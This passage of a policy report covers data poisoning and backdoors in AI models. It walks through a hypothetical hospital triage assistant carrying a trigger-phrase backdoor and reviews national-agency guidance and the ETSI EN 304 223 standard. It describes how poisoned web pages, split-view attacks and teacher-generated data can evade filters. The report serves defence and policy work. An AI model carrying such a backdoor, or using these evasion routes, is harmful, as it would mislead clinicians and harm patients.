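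They use the calculation to show that even an extremely accurate filter isn't enough. But it also shows that one company's filter could multiply the attacker's work a thousandfold, which would be a serious obstacle for anyone without a publishing network. The result depends on assumptions that nobody has tested at this scale, and an attacker who knew how the filter worked could write pages to evade it.

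Large developers could therefore do much of the work of protecting the base models they train. They could not protect models that other organisations release, the small supplier's labelled cases, or the guidelines on the hospital's own server. Relying on developers also assumes that they are trustworthy. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives as a possible threat, because an executive may be able to override security controls and present unusual access as normal business. A company is poorly placed to investigate its own chief executive, so outside checks would be useful even if every developer were technically excellent.

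### The economics of checking

An invented example shows why a worthwhile check may not happen. Suppose the curator of a public dataset could screen it for poison at a cost of 10. Clean data is worth 2 to the curator, who has a reputation to protect, and 3 to each of eight organisations that build products on it, because it reduces their expected losses from attacks. The total gain is 2 + (8 × 3) = 26, or 16 after the cost of screening. But the curator would lose 8 by paying for the screening alone, and any one of the organisations would lose 7, so if everybody decides separately, nobody screens the data.

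Economists call this a free-rider problem. Once the clean version is online, users who paid nothing benefit as much as those who paid, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else. Cooperation is still possible. The curator and three users would together gain 11, enough to cover the bill, and none of the three would want to drop out, because the others would then gain only 8 and the deal would collapse. But the deal is hard to start, because each of the eight users would prefer to be one of the five who pay nothing.

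If one large company ran four of the eight products, it would gain 12 and could profitably pay for the screening by itself. The other four users would be protected for free if the company published the cleaned dataset, but it might prefer to keep the clean copy as an advantage over its competitors.

The figure of 3 also counts only each user's own losses. Hershkovitz describes how someone could hide a real disease outbreak by poisoning a public-health system that monitors social media for signs of disease. Most of the people harmed would have no connection with the dataset, and their losses would not appear in any user's budget.

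There are several ways to fund the screening. Each would produce the same overall gain of 16 if it worked perfectly, but they differ in who pays and how they fail.

| Remedy | Who pays the 10 | Curator's net result | Each user's net result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing | Curator 2, each user 1 | 0 | +2 | Users can hide or refuse |
| Liability for the curator | Curator | −8 | +3 | Victims must prove the cause |
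| Public funding | Curator 2, taxpayers 8 | 0 | +3 | Officials must choose what to fund |
| Required minimum | Curator | −8 | +3 | The rule may cost more than it saves |

Cost sharing leaves nobody worse off, but the curator has to find the users, who often download public datasets anonymously, and persuade them to admit what clean data is worth to them.

Liability works through the threat of damages. If the curator had to compensate all eight users for skipping the check, it would owe 24, so it would rather spend 10 on the check. The threat is weaker if victims can't prove their case, which is likely when nobody can trace a model's behaviour to a particular file. In this example, users would need to win at least one claim in three for screening to be cheaper for the curator. A volunteer curator might instead respond to the threat by taking the dataset down.

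*How to improve cybersecurity for artificial intelligence*, a Brookings policy brief from about 2020, proposes making AI developers liable instead. Governments would set baseline requirements, such as certification or an audit, and a developer that failed to meet them would pay for the damage if a poisoning attack then compromised its system. This is more practical, because a developer has revenue and can pay a curator for clean data, and the injured party knows whom to pursue. It would presumably give the hospital little help against a developer that met every requirement and still missed the poisoned data.

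A public grant slightly larger than 8 would make screening worthwhile for the curator, but a government that counted only benefits to its own residents might refuse to fund it. If the curator and three users were at home and five users were abroad, the national gain would be 11, just above the cost. With only two users at home, it would be 8, and the government would leave others to pay even though the worldwide gain would still be 26. This gap between national and worldwide gains is the most concrete reason for countries to act together on shared datasets.

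Governments already pay for some of the research. The TrojAI programme publicly released its collections of poisoned models, and Reese and colleagues report that researchers around the world used them, though they had hoped to involve more outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne want IARPA and similar agencies to hire three more programme managers to work on detecting compromised models, securing the computers that train them, and controlling models that nobody fully trusts.

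A required minimum stops curators and developers from waiting for one another, because none of them can save money by leaving the check to others. It can also waste money, as with a dataset that has only two users, where screening would cost 10 and bring a gain of 8. Comiter proposed making precautions compulsory for government systems, for companies selling AI to the government, and for private uses in which an attack would have severe consequences, and optional elsewhere. This rule is easier to apply to a finished product than to a dataset, because the same images may end up in a computer game and in medical software, and the curator may never learn of either.

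### Rules that suit the companies

The effect of a required minimum depends partly on who writes it. Comiter modeled his proposal on the security rules for payment cards, which the card companies set themselves. Card networks and banks lose money and customers when fraud spreads, so they have some reason to be strict. An AI developer has less reason to be strict if its customers bear most of the loss. A large developer might even welcome an expensive rule, because it can spread the cost over more products than a small competitor can.

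The think tank Brookings expected private businesses to do much of the auditing and certification because they dominate AI development. It discloses that Microsoft supports the initiative that produced the brief, and says that donations do not influence its findings. Microsoft's support still shows how hard it is to find advice on this subject without some link to the industry.

Excluding companies would not solve the problem, because they have the models, the training data and many of the people who understand them. Their involvement doesn't always soften the findings. Anthropic's researchers worked with a government institute on the 250-document study, and the result was awkward for every company that trains on web text, including Anthropic. Companies could reasonably supply evidence while people who don't sell AI decide how much protection to require. That works only if the public side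 has enough expertise to question that evidence.

### When screening is worth buying

The example assumed the screening works. If it prevented only half of the expected losses, the total gain would fall to 13, still more than the cost. If it prevented less than about 38%, it would not be worth buying even if everyone cooperated. Data filters hardly weakened the teacher-model attack by Draganov and colleagues, so a group that pooled its money to buy them for that purpose would have wasted it. Against attacks of that kind, the case for jointly funding research is stronger.

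Hershkovitz reports that many organisations accept some risk of poisoning because heavy screening slows development, uses a lot of computing and discards good data. Organisations also rarely know how a clean version of their model would behave, which makes the expense of screening hard to justify before something has gone wrong. Banerjee and Aarne contrast poisoning with outages. When a service fails, customers complain and revenue falls at once, so companies invest in reliability. A backdoor produces no such signal. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market pressure alone will lead companies to fund the necessary work, though they accept that companies have reputations to protect.

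The dataset maintainers who added integrity checks after the warning from Carlini and colleagues are a partial counterexample to the claim that joint action is necessary. Publishing hashes takes little work, so the maintainers' own interest was probably enough reason to do it. Joint funding matters more for expensive checks, such as reviewing a large fine-tuning set or searching a model for unknown triggers.

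### Evidence in several hands

Suppose that the rare phrase that triggers the triage assistant's backdoor appears once a year in a patient's notes at each of 60 hospitals. Staff at each hospital see a single unexplained delay and probably blame a busy night. Someone who could read all 60 records might notice the shared phrase. Hershkovitz makes a similar point about electricity grids and logistics, where the effects of poisoning would look like normal variation or equipment trouble. He also suggests that one attack could distort systems in several sectors at once and that no sector would recognise the pattern alone, but he gives no example.

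The evidence is less scattered when a developer runs the model on its own computers and customers reach it over the internet. The developer then receives the requests from all 60 hospitals and could search them for odd phrases, if its contracts and privacy law allowed it to keep them. It still would not learn which patients were harmed. When hospitals run a downloaded model themselves, the requests are scattered too.

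Legal risk can also keep evidence of poisoning scattered among companies. Competitors who exchange information risk accusations of forming a cartel, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that existing American exemptions for sharing security information may not cover attacks such as data poisoning. They want the government to provide explicit legal protection. Even with that protection, pooling evidence would help only after the poison had affected somebody.

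### What governments can and cannot add

A government can force a company to act, while others in the chain can do so only through a contract. Contracts can still achieve a good deal, however, and a government is a very large customer. Banerjee and Aarne regard its purchasing power as a way to reward good security without heavy regulation.

Prosecution is a limited tool against data poisoning. The same two researchers note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has tested that law against an employee who used authorized access to poison a model. Prosecutors may be unable to reach an attacker abroad at all.

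Governments have an advantage in intelligence because their agencies have spent decades tracking foreign spies and can sometimes identify who is behind an attack. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American infrastructure and military networks. The exercise exposed weak defences and helped bring about what became US Cyber Command. But private researchers find weaknesses too. Reese and colleagues describe how the security company Wiz gained access to customers' private AI files on a platform run by the software company SAP, and to private models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

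Governments also have conflicting interests, because an agency that hopes to use an attack technique has a reason not to warn others about it. Comiter discussed AI attacks as a weapon that states might use, and noted that people living under an oppressive government might use them to escape surveillance.

Cooperation with governments can also be slow, while an attacker can edit a web page at any time without approval. Sceptics have some evidence of this slowness. Comiter proposed compulsory precautions in August 2019. In 2026 Banerjee and Aarne were still recommending that NIST write *voluntary* security standards for the most advanced developers, and their plan for government-led test attacks would become compulsory for some federal contractors only in its third year.

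How much the speed of change matters depends on the measure. A rule that developers must record where each dataset came from doesn't go out of date when someone invents a new kind of trigger, but a list of approved detection tests might be obsolete before a committee had finished it. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* argues that the speed of change is a reason for joint work, because governments, researchers and companies cannot keep up in isolation. This is a good reason for technical staff to be in regular contact, but a weaker one for sending every decision through a committee.

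### Dividing the work

The case for involving several professions is easiest to see if the hospital begins to suspect its triage assistant.

Engineers at the supplier and the developer can run the model on thousands of altered patient notes, inspect its parameters and retrain it. They know how it works, but they usually test whether it performs well on data that nobody has tampered with, and they may have little experience of looking for deception.

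Security professionals start by asking who could have changed the files. They preserve the logs and check whether the same person reached other systems. These methods might find nothing in this case, since nobody broke in and the model file is exactly the one the developer released. Banerjee and Aarne observe that teams skilled at breaking into networks typically lack expertise in attacking machine learning, while specialists in machine-learning attacks may not know how intelligence services operate. They recommend testing the two kinds of attack separately, so that nobody has to find the few people who can do both.

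Academic researchers have no product to protect and can publish findings that a popular defence fails. They can also spend years on a problem that will not earn money. But they rarely have access to a company's training data or a hospital's records, so much of their evidence comes from smaller models that they have poisoned themselves.

Policymakers decide how much risk the hospital may pass on to patients, who pays for research, and what companies must disclose. They depend on the other groups to tell them whether a proposed test works, and many lack the technical background to judge the answer. Hershkovitz sees the same misunderstanding in the American debates of the 1990s about precision warfare, when strategists promised "information dominance" and engineers doubted that the systems could deliver it.

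The usual list of four professions leaves out nurses, who are more likely than any of the four to notice that an urgent patient has been given a low priority. Any arrangement that begins with a meeting of experts needs a way for nurses' reports to reach them.

It also needs to say who does what. When everybody is responsible for a task, each party can reasonably assume that someone else has done it, and the sceptics are right that appeals for shared responsibility can make this worse. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* is open to this criticism because it proposes common tests, better channels for reporting weaknesses and regular talks between governments and companies, but names no organisation that would be at fault if these did not happen. One remedy is to divide the checks and make a single party answerable to the buyer, so that a patient's lawyer would know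 where to begin. The developer would vouch for its choice of sources and the hospital for its own guidelines. The supplier would vouch for its labelled cases and, under its contract with the hospital, for having obtained the developer's assurances.

### Is poisoning the right priority?

A hospital with a small security budget may have more urgent worries than a backdoor in its triage software. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing "in the wild", and that searches of public model collections with the TrojAI programme's detectors have found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They did find reports of uploaded models carrying ordinary malicious code. The searches are weak evidence of safety because the detectors work badly on large models, but they don't suggest that backdoors are widespread.

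Writers also disagree about who would attack. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and leave criminal gangs off their list of main threats, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. Hershkovitz believes criminals have uses for poisoning, such as training a bank's software to overlook fraud, and reports that some already sell it as a service. If Banerjee and Aarne are right, defence ministries have much more reason to worry about poisoning than district hospitals do.

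Some defences against poisoning also help against ransomware and dishonest employees, including access controls, tamper-proof logs, records of where software and data came from, and a plan for working without a compromised system. A hospital can justify these without believing that any poisoning has occurred. Searching for unknown triggers helps only against poisoning, and a hospital could not do it anyway. It makes more sense for public research agencies and the largest developers to pay for that work, and for the hospital to spend its money first on backups, staff accounts and giving nurses the authority to overrule the machine.

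## Joint guidance from national cybersecurity agencies

National cybersecurity agencies have for years recommended ordinary security measures such as backups, tight control of staff accounts and plans for working without a failed system. Since 2023 they have also published advice on AI, often jointly with agencies in other countries. This joint guidance is free to the public, and following it is voluntary.

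### How several agencies publish one document

One agency usually leads the writing, and others contribute and put their names on the result. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led work on the first large document of this kind, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023. It worked with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NCSC's announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, also credited industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries, for a total of 23 public bodies from 18 countries.

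The guidelines list 17 other organisations as contributors, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the research institute RAND. No company signed the guidelines, but Computer Weekly quoted Paul Brucciani, a security adviser at WithSecure, who listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. Amazon was not a contributor either. Brucciani was right that the European Union was absent, although agencies from six of its member states signed.

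The agencies call signing "co-sealing", which means that each lets the document appear under its own name as advice it endorses. A co-sealing agency doesn't promise to enforce the advice or to follow it in its own AI projects. The agencies behind the 2023 guidelines provided them "as is" and disclaimed liability for any loss caused by their use. However, Claire W wrote in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a post on the NCSC's blog, that the two lead agencies, the NCSC and CISA, would review the guidelines regularly and welcomed feedback on how organisations had implemented them.

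Co-sealing can also change what a document contains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published its advice on AI supply chains without partners, on 16 October 2025. Agencies from seven other countries joined it in a revision, which NCSC-NZ released on 6 March 2026. According to the Australian agency's list of changes, the revision kept much the same structure but added sections on quarantining outside data, testing a model's performance and assessing the integrity of the supply chain.

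Signatories sometimes publish their own editions of joint guidance. The Australian edition of the 2026 guidance on AI agents recommends adopting these systems "with security in mind", while the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI*, issued in July 2026, recommends adopting them "cautiously". The difference is small, but a supplier's contract that refers to the joint guidance should name the edition.

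### The series since 2023

The 2023 guidelines are for providers, meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. They mention data poisoning only briefly. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, led by Australia and published in January 2024, is for users. CISA listed data poisoning first among six threats when it announced that document. The NSA led the next one, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in April 2024. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* explains that the NSA-led document is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed, which would include the hospital.

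*AI Data Security*, also led by the NSA, followed in May 2025 and deals with poisoning at far greater length. The NSA (2025) called it critically relevant to system owners in the US Department of Defense and its contractors. Canada's agency had signed the NSA's guidance a year earlier but did not sign this one, and the NSA gave no reason.

The agencies then turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through other software with little supervision. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, has the broadest restrictions of the agencies' joint guidance. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The triage assistant only makes suggestions to a nurse, and letting it reorder the queue by itself would be hard to reconcile with this advice. The document mentions poisoned training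 data in one sentence, because it mostly concerns agents with too many permissions and the difficulty of tracing their actions.

In June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a short appeal to company leaders. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have long shared intelligence. The agency heads warned that advanced AI would transform cyberattacks within months rather than years. They asked leaders to reduce the number of exposed systems, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse for incidents, and acknowledged that these actions were "not new". The statement doesn't mention data poisoning. It covers attackers who use AI, not those who tamper with it as in the hospital's case.

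| Date | Document | Lead | Countries with a signatory | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | UK, with US | 18 | Providers of AI systems |
| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australia | 11 | Users of AI systems |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | US | 5 | Organisations running systems made by others |
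| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | US | 4 | Organisations using AI, especially in defence and infrastructure |
| March 2026 | *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (supply chains) | Australia | 8 | Organisations that build or buy AI |
| May 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Australia | 5 | Government, infrastructure and industry |
| June 2026 | *The AI shift in cyber risk* | Five Eyes agencies jointly | 5 | Company leaders |

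### The three risks in AI Data Security

The NSA and its partners divide the dangers to AI data into three areas: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift.

The section on the supply chain covers data and models that come from somebody else. Its advice on curated datasets is precise. Curators should publish hashes, periodically download their own collections again to check for changes, and certify as far as they can that a dataset was clean when published. The advice on pages crawled in bulk from the web is much weaker. One suggestion is to rely on consensus, for instance by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker with a single website would fail that test, but the Pravda network might pass it, because the test counts copies without checking whether they are independent.

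The agencies admit that filtering web data is still a research problem and that they can't yet prescribe precise methods. They advise organisations not to use web-crawled datasets if they lack the resources to check them. The small supplier of the triage assistant did not use such a dataset itself, but its base model was trained on one, and the agencies warn that models can pose the same danger.

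The section on maliciously modified data comes closest to what most researchers mean by poisoning. It recommends searching for statistically unusual examples before training, filtering data before every round of training or fine-tuning, and combining several models so that the others can outvote a poisoned one. These methods suit crude attacks, but the poisoned answers that Draganov and colleagues produced with a teacher model were not statistically unusual enough for the filters they tested to catch.

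The agencies suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, provided there are only a few. The 250-document result that Souly and colleagues published in the same year counts against this advice. Clean text did slowly weaken one of their backdoors, so the advice has some value, but developers can't assume that a bigger dataset is safer.

The section also includes problems that need no attacker, such as missing descriptions of the data, unrepresentative samples and accidental duplicates.

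Data drift is the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs as real-world data becomes less like the training data. A virus scanner might encounter a new kind of malicious program, or a merger might change which employees normally open which files. The remedies include monitoring and regular retraining on recent data. Retraining also gives attackers another chance to insert poisoned data, so the agencies want developers to retest a system whenever they feed it new data or user feedback.

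### Hashes, digital signatures and provenance records

Much of the agencies' advice on tampering depends on three techniques, which solve different parts of the problem.

When a curator adds an X-ray to a public dataset, her software can run the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit number. The same file always produces the same hash. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. The curator publishes the hash beside the link to the image. A developer who later downloads the image can compute its hash again and discard the file if the two hashes differ.

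Checking a file against the hash in the curator's list stops an attacker who has bought the expired domain and replaced the X-ray. It doesn't stop one who can also edit the list, because they can replace the published hash with the hash of their own file. It also doesn't catch a false edit that reaches a Wikipedia snapshot before anyone computes the snapshot's hash, since every later copy will match that hash.

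A digital signature protects the list. The curator's software creates a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign the list, the software computes the list's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. The developer's software then uses the public key to check the signature against the list. The check passes only if the list is unchanged and the signer held the private key, so an attacker without that key can't edit the list and produce a new signature that passes.

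The developer must also know that the public key belongs to the curator. The NSA and its partners recommend using a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities and certifies who owns each key. They also want the person who makes each change to sign it, using methods designed to withstand attacks from future quantum computers.

But a developer can use a signature to check who supplied the data, not whether the data are true. The check will still succeed if the curator copied a planted page in good faith and signed the collection, if a bribed clinician signed wrong labels, or if a thief signed with a stolen private key. The signature is still useful after someone discovers the fraud, because the supplier can find every label the clinician signed and have somebody else redo them.

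A provenance record extends this to the whole history of the data. The first entry might give the web address of the X-ray, the date of the download, the file's hash and the signature of the person who collected it. If someone later crops the image, the record gains a second entry with the new hash, a description of the change and another signature. Each entry can also contain the hash of the entry before it, so secretly altering an early entry breaks its link to the next one.

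An insider who alone controls such a record could change one entry and rewrite all the later ones to match. The record is much harder to forge if several people sign entries with their own keys, or if an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed database that users can only add to, so that nobody acting alone can alter the data undetected. Developers should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the training and audit the whole database.

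A record of where data came from is most useful when a source turns out to be bad. A developer who learns that a website changed hands in March can look up everything collected from it since then, and every model trained on that material. Without the record, the developer would have to search the entire training set. But the record can't show what happened before it began, and most web pages come with no history. NCSC-NZ and its partners describe fuller tracking, from a dataset's creation onward, as still in development. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that content credentials, the signed statements of origin and editing that some creators attach to pictures, do not establish whether a picture is "true".

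### The ten practices and the triage assistant

*AI Data Security* also lists ten general practices for protecting data. The table applies them to the triage assistant, with an assessment of what each one stops if the responsible party carries it out properly.

| Practice | What it can stop | What it misses | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Data from unknown or discredited sources | False material planted in a trusted source | Developer for web text, supplier for past cases, hospital for guidelines |
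| Check integrity with hashes | Changes made after someone computed the hash | Anything false before that | Curator and developer for the public dataset; developer and supplier for the base model |
| Sign data and revisions | Forged or anonymous changes | Errors or lies by an authorised signer; stolen keys | Curator, developer, supplier's labellers, hospital's guideline editors |
| Use trusted computing infrastructure | Tampering while a computer processes the data | Poison already in the data | Developer, supplier, and the hospital if it runs the assistant itself |
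| Classify data and control access | Changes by outsiders and unauthorised staff | Insiders whose jobs require access | Supplier for past cases, hospital for guidelines |
| Encrypt data | Eavesdropping, and many kinds of interference in transit | Poison added before encryption | Every party, for the data it holds or sends |
| Use certified secure storage | Attempts to break the encryption on stored data | Changes through a legitimate account | Every party that stores data |
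| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Exposure of patients' details | Most poisoning | Hospital before sharing records; supplier before training |
| Delete data securely | Recovery of records from discarded drives | Poisoning | Every party that retires equipment |
| Repeat risk assessments | Defences that have fallen out of date | Attacks nobody thinks to look for | Every party; only the hospital can include what happened to patients |

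Encryption, certified storage, privacy techniques and secure deletion mainly keep people from reading data they shouldn't see. Poisoning requires the ability to add to the data or change it. The list therefore does less against poisoning than its length suggests, though a hospital still needs those practices to protect patients' records.

Some data protection measures can make poisoning harder to detect or investigate. Federated learning, a privacy technique, lets several hospitals train a model together without pooling their patients' records, so no one can inspect all the data for poison. Deleting old training data may remove the evidence an investigator would need.

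How much the practices help depends on where the attacker got in. Someone might break into the hospital's server and raise the temperature at which its guideline treats a fever as an emergency. The assistant would reject the altered copy if the editors signed every version and the assistant checked the signature before using the document. The hospital can arrange this with its supplier, without help from the base model's developer.

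If an attacker instead replaced the base model on the hosting platform with a doctored copy, the supplier could detect the swap by comparing hashes, provided the developer had published a hash somewhere the attacker couldn't change it. The 2023 guidelines advise developers to compute and share hashes or signatures of their model files as soon as training ends. A dishonest labeller at the supplier could still corrupt past cases despite the signatures, but the supplier could trace the damage afterwards.

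The hospital in the triage case could carry out every practice in the table and still receive the original backdoor, which the base model learned from planted web pages. The developer trained on those pages as it found them, so its hashes would match and its signature on the finished model would be genuine. Only the developer could have excluded the pages, and it would have needed a reason to distrust them.

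### Fast, free and seldom measured

The strongest argument for joint guidance is speed. Brucciani noted that guidelines are quick to produce because they need no legislation, and revising the Australian supply-chain advice took less than five months even with eight countries involved. Guidance still lags behind research. Carlini and colleagues described split-view and frontrunning poisoning in 2023, and the NSA and its partners published their detailed advice on both in 2025.

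Agreement among many countries also gives a small supplier one set of advice to follow in several markets. But that agreement doesn't make the underlying claims more reliable, because agencies may repeat one another. NCSC-NZ and its partners cite *AI Data Security*, which several of them had signed, as evidence that poisoning is already happening. *AI Data Security* describes poisoning as a viable threat but doesn't identify an actual attack. The 2026 guidance also refers to other research that found victims, without naming any.

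SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) criticised the first guidelines as "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security principles. The criticism is partly fair, but familiar advice may be what a district hospital most needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners argue that organisations should handle AI security within their existing security work, since AI systems are also ordinary software running on ordinary networks.

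A more serious weakness is that the guidance assigns responsibility without the means to enforce it. The 2023 guidelines state that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users usually can't see or assess the risks. It is sensible to make providers responsible for protecting the hospital. But Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, went too far when he called the guidelines a historic agreement that developers must invest in protecting customers, since no developer had agreed to anything. The guidelines also advise providers to hold their suppliers to the same standards they apply to other software. Resilient Cyber's *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development* objected that volunteers who maintain free software are not suppliers in this sense. The triage firm downloaded its base model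 for free and may have no contract that lets it demand better security.

The later documents give buyers more to ask suppliers for. NCSC-NZ and its partners advise organisations to obtain an AI bill of materials (a list of the datasets, models and software in a product) and to write security requirements and who is responsible for what into contracts. A hospital can do both without controlling any training data. *AI Data Security* is less useful to a hospital, because most of its ten practices are for whoever holds the data. The documents are free, but the NCSC and its partners accepted in 2023 that building security in from the start takes significant resources throughout a system's life.

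The agencies have published little evidence of whether anyone follows the advice. It does reach people. The American Hospital Association posted a copy of the 2023 guidelines, and the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Agencies Warn of Agentic AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) passed on the guidance on agents five days after its release. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to two of the joint documents, and the 2023 text has since led to formal standards. But hospitals that receive the guidance may not act on it. The NSA and its partners built on their 2024 deployment advice in *AI Data Security* but didn't report how many organisations had adopted the earlier advice.

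Outsiders could easily check whether some of the advice is being followed. Anyone can see whether a public dataset comes with hashes, or whether a developer publishes signatures for its model files. Carlini and colleagues did a similar count among the dataset maintainers they had warned. The agencies could repeat it every year at little cost and ask a sample of hospitals whether their suppliers had provided a bill of materials.

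## Formal standards: from a code of practice to ETSI and ISO

The guidelines that the British and American agencies published in 2023 became a British code of practice, then a technical specification, and a formal standard built on them was complete in December 2025. Different people had to agree to the advice at each stage. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) separately spent about four years on its own document about attacks on AI.

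### How standards bodies work

A standards body provides the rules and the meeting place, and experts from its member organisations write the standards. They form a committee, agree on a draft, collect comments and vote. Organisations can join ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, directly. ETSI (2025) counted more than 900 members from 62 countries, including companies, universities and government bodies. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as DIN in Germany. ISO writes computing standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so the names of those standards begin with ISO/IEC.

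An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification by itself, but a European Standard needs the approval of the national standards bodies, which then have to issue it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

These texts use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company that claims to follow a standard must meet every "shall" that applies to it but may skip a "should" if it has reason to. Neither word creates a legal duty.

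### From consultation to European Standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted on a draft code from May to August 2024, planning from the start to take the result to ETSI. According to the UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. The consultation drew 123 responses, and 80% of those who answered the main question supported the plan. Opponents mostly argued that a new standard was unnecessary or that the government should make the requirements compulsory immediately. NCSC's slide deck *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* adds that there were 12 workshops and that five of the responses came from governments.

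In light of the responses, the government added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models. It also required developers who pass model components to others to publish hashes for them, which the draft had only recommended. Some respondents found the rules on red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would, too detailed for a field with no agreed international method, so the government cut them back.

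Respondents most often asked for more detail. The draft was detailed enough for 45% of them, which the UK government's reply called a majority, while 32% disagreed and the rest were unsure. Even those who were satisfied most often asked for more guidance. The government kept the same level of detail and paid the technology company Kainos to write a separate implementation guide. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was published with that guide on 31 January.

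ETSI announced its technical specification, TS 104 223, less than three months later. ETSI (2025) kept nearly all of the Code's wording, but extended the definition of end-users beyond UK consumers and explained how the roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act. ETSI also published the implementation guide as a companion report. The guide's examples include a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and books appointments.

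Between 8 September and 8 December 2025, national standards bodies commented and voted on turning the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that over 30 countries took part. It also credits members of ISO/IEC committees and the experts writing standards for the AI Act. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. Estonia's edition of the ETSI text became valid on 31 December 2025.

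The vote gave the text more authority but hardly changed it. The requirements under the first ten principles are word for word the same in the specification and the standard. The main change was to the status of 21 outside documents, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a G7 code of conduct. The specification listed them all as necessary for applying it, while the standard lists them as useful background that nobody has to follow. The new listing is more sensible, since a small supplier could hardly be expected to comply with one American company's internal policy.

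At least two drafting errors remained after the vote. One provision on checking data refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for rules on open-source systems, but that clause contains none. The other error is in the definition of "affected entities," a category the British government created because respondents complained that "end-users" left out people affected by AI systems they don't use. The Code, the specification and the standard all define affected entities as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems, where the drafters presumably meant "indirectly affected."

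### What EN 304 223 contains

The standard has 13 principles divided into 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain at least one requirement and 23 only recommend.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a requirement | Provisions that only recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
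| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

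Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. Organisations that run a system must log its actions and those of its users, but the standard only recommends that they analyse the logs. This leniency is odd because a backdoor shows no signs until the system is in use.

Most duties fall on three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators install or maintain one, for themselves or for others under contract. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. An organisation can hold several roles. End-users mainly receive information and protection, though they also have to keep sensitive data safe.

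In the triage case, the company that trained the base model is a developer. The small supplier is also a developer because it adapted that model, and it is a system operator too if its contract covers installing the assistant. The hospital is a system operator and the custodian of its own clinical guidelines. The curator of the public dataset is a data custodian, and the nurses are end-users. Patients fit none of these categories. They aren't end-users because they don't use the assistant, and the literal definition of affected entities excludes them because they are directly affected by it.

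### The provisions on training data and poisoning

The standard defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into training datasets. This is narrower than the sense that also covers tampering with documents a running system looks up. If somebody altered the hospital's guidelines, only the general provisions on protecting assets and checking inputs would apply.

The table lists the provisions on training data or poisoning. The last column gives an assessment of whether an outsider, such as a buyer or an independent tester, could verify that a company had complied.

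| Provision | What it asks for | Force | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Systems that withstand adversarial attacks, which by definition include poisoning | Shall | Could prove failure, never success |
| 5.1.2-3 | An audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | Shall | Yes, with access to records |
| 5.1.2-5 | Uses that suit the sensitivity of the training data | Shall | Only as a matter of judgement |
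| 5.1.3-1 | An analysis of threats, covering data poisoning | Analysis: shall; poisoning: should | Yes, with access to the analysis |
| 5.2.1-4 | Protection of sensitive data, such as training data, from unauthorised access | Shall | Partly, through authorised attempts to break in |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Checks and cleaning of data and inputs, repeated when a model changes in response to feedback | Shall | That checks happened, but not whether they were good enough |
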